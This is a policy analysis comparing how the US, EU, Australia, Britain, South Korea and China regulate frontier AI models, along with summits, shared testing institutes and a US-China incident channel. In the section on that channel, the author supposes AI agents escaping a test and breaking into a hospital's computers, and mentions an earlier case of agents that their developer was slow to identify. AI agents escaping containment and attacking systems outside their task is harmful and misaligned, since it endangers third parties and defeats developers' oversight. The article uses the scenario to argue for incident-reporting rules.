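The best argument against a federal ceiling on state rules is that Congress is slow. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have stopped states from regulating frontier models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Three years before that draft, no government had a frontier AI law. A federal floor, with a single reporting form and a requirement that states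 accept one another's audits, would remove most of the duplication, and Congress could still override individual state rules that turned out badly.

### Europe, Asia and Australia

| Government | Main instrument | The most it can do to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher, and withdraw the model |
| Australia | Planned law | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |
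| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by AISI | Nothing under a frontier AI law, since it has none |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Order it to correct a breach, and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it refuses |
| China | Rules for AI services offered to the public | Suspend the service |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission's handling of Meta will be a good test of whether the Code is voluntary in practice.

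Australia plans a new regulator that would work with the country's AI Safety Institute. According to Piper Alderman, frontier companies that want to operate there would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety frameworks;
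- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The independent evaluation goes further than California's law. But the Australian government hasn't published a draft or said which companies the rules would cover, who would evaluate the models, or when the duties would start. Its main leverage is access to the Australian market, but a developer might release a model there late, or not at all, if the terms were much stricter than elsewhere.

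Britain probably has the strongest public testing institute, but it has no frontier AI law. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The institute's expertise gives Britain more influence than its legal powers alone would, but only while developers choose to cooperate.

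South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for handling safety incidents. Its decree uses the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds further conditions. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer. The requirement that large foreign companies appoint a local representative may prove more useful than the fines, because it gives officials someone to question.

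China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion. Chinese officials can therefore examine a model before its public launch, which no American law provides for. Much of the concern is political, however, as the Measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The Measures exempt models that aren't offered to the public in China, including those a company uses only internally. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the frameworks required by California and New York must cover internal use.

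China relies mainly on guidance and company promises to address catastrophic risk. Its national safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and AI help with weapons, but it isn't binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments on red-team testing, safety staff and transparency. Unlike the companies that signed in Seoul, they didn't agree to set thresholds beyond which they would stop.

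### Summits, shared tests and a line to Beijing

Governments met in Seoul in 2024 to discuss safety, in Paris in 2025 for an "AI Action Summit" and in New Delhi in 2026 for an "AI Impact Summit". CSIS finds that the meetings turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The broader agenda brought in countries that care more about access to AI than about frontier risks, but it left no government body to check the Seoul commitments.

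The testing institutes have continued to cooperate on technical work. Their network launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare methods, which can show whether a result depends on the language of the test or on the testers' setup. The network has no power over developers, and China isn't a member.

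After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

The channel could be valuable even if the dialogue achieves nothing. Suppose an American developer's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington can't explain the attack if it doesn't know the agents were American, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face case. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed a convention that specifies which nuclear accidents a country must report and what it must tell its neighbours. Without similar definitions and better tracing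 of agents, an AI channel would do little more than let officials contact each other.

The two governments are also competing while they talk. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Wiblin thinks tighter controls would strengthen the American position in any later treaty talks. But the controls could just as easily convince Beijing that talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

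### Could one government accept another's tests?

If governments trusted one another's work, a developer could file one report or undergo one set of tests for several countries. In a similar arrangement, American and European drug regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections to avoid duplicate visits, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

Incident reports would be the easiest place to start. California, New York and the EU all ask what happened and when, so a common form could cover those facts and add questions for each regulator. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of their own, but neither state's law extends this to foreign standards. Officials would also need permission to exchange confidential reports, and developers would worry that secrets disclosed to one government might leak from another.

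Test results are harder to share because they depend heavily on how the tests are set up. A foreign government might receive only the conclusions of CAISI's classified work, and the EU would need extra tests for the risks that only its Code covers. Still, AISI and CAISI have jointly assessed the open-weight model Kimi K3, which shows that two governments can agree on methods when neither needs a developer's permission.

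National governments will probably keep deciding for a long time whether a model is safe enough. Two governments can accept the same evidence and still disagree about how much risk to tolerate, especially if the developer is based in one of their countries and pays taxes there. Trust between allies is also fragile. Britain can hardly rely on shared testing if the US government can ask developers to leave AISI out, as it did in September.
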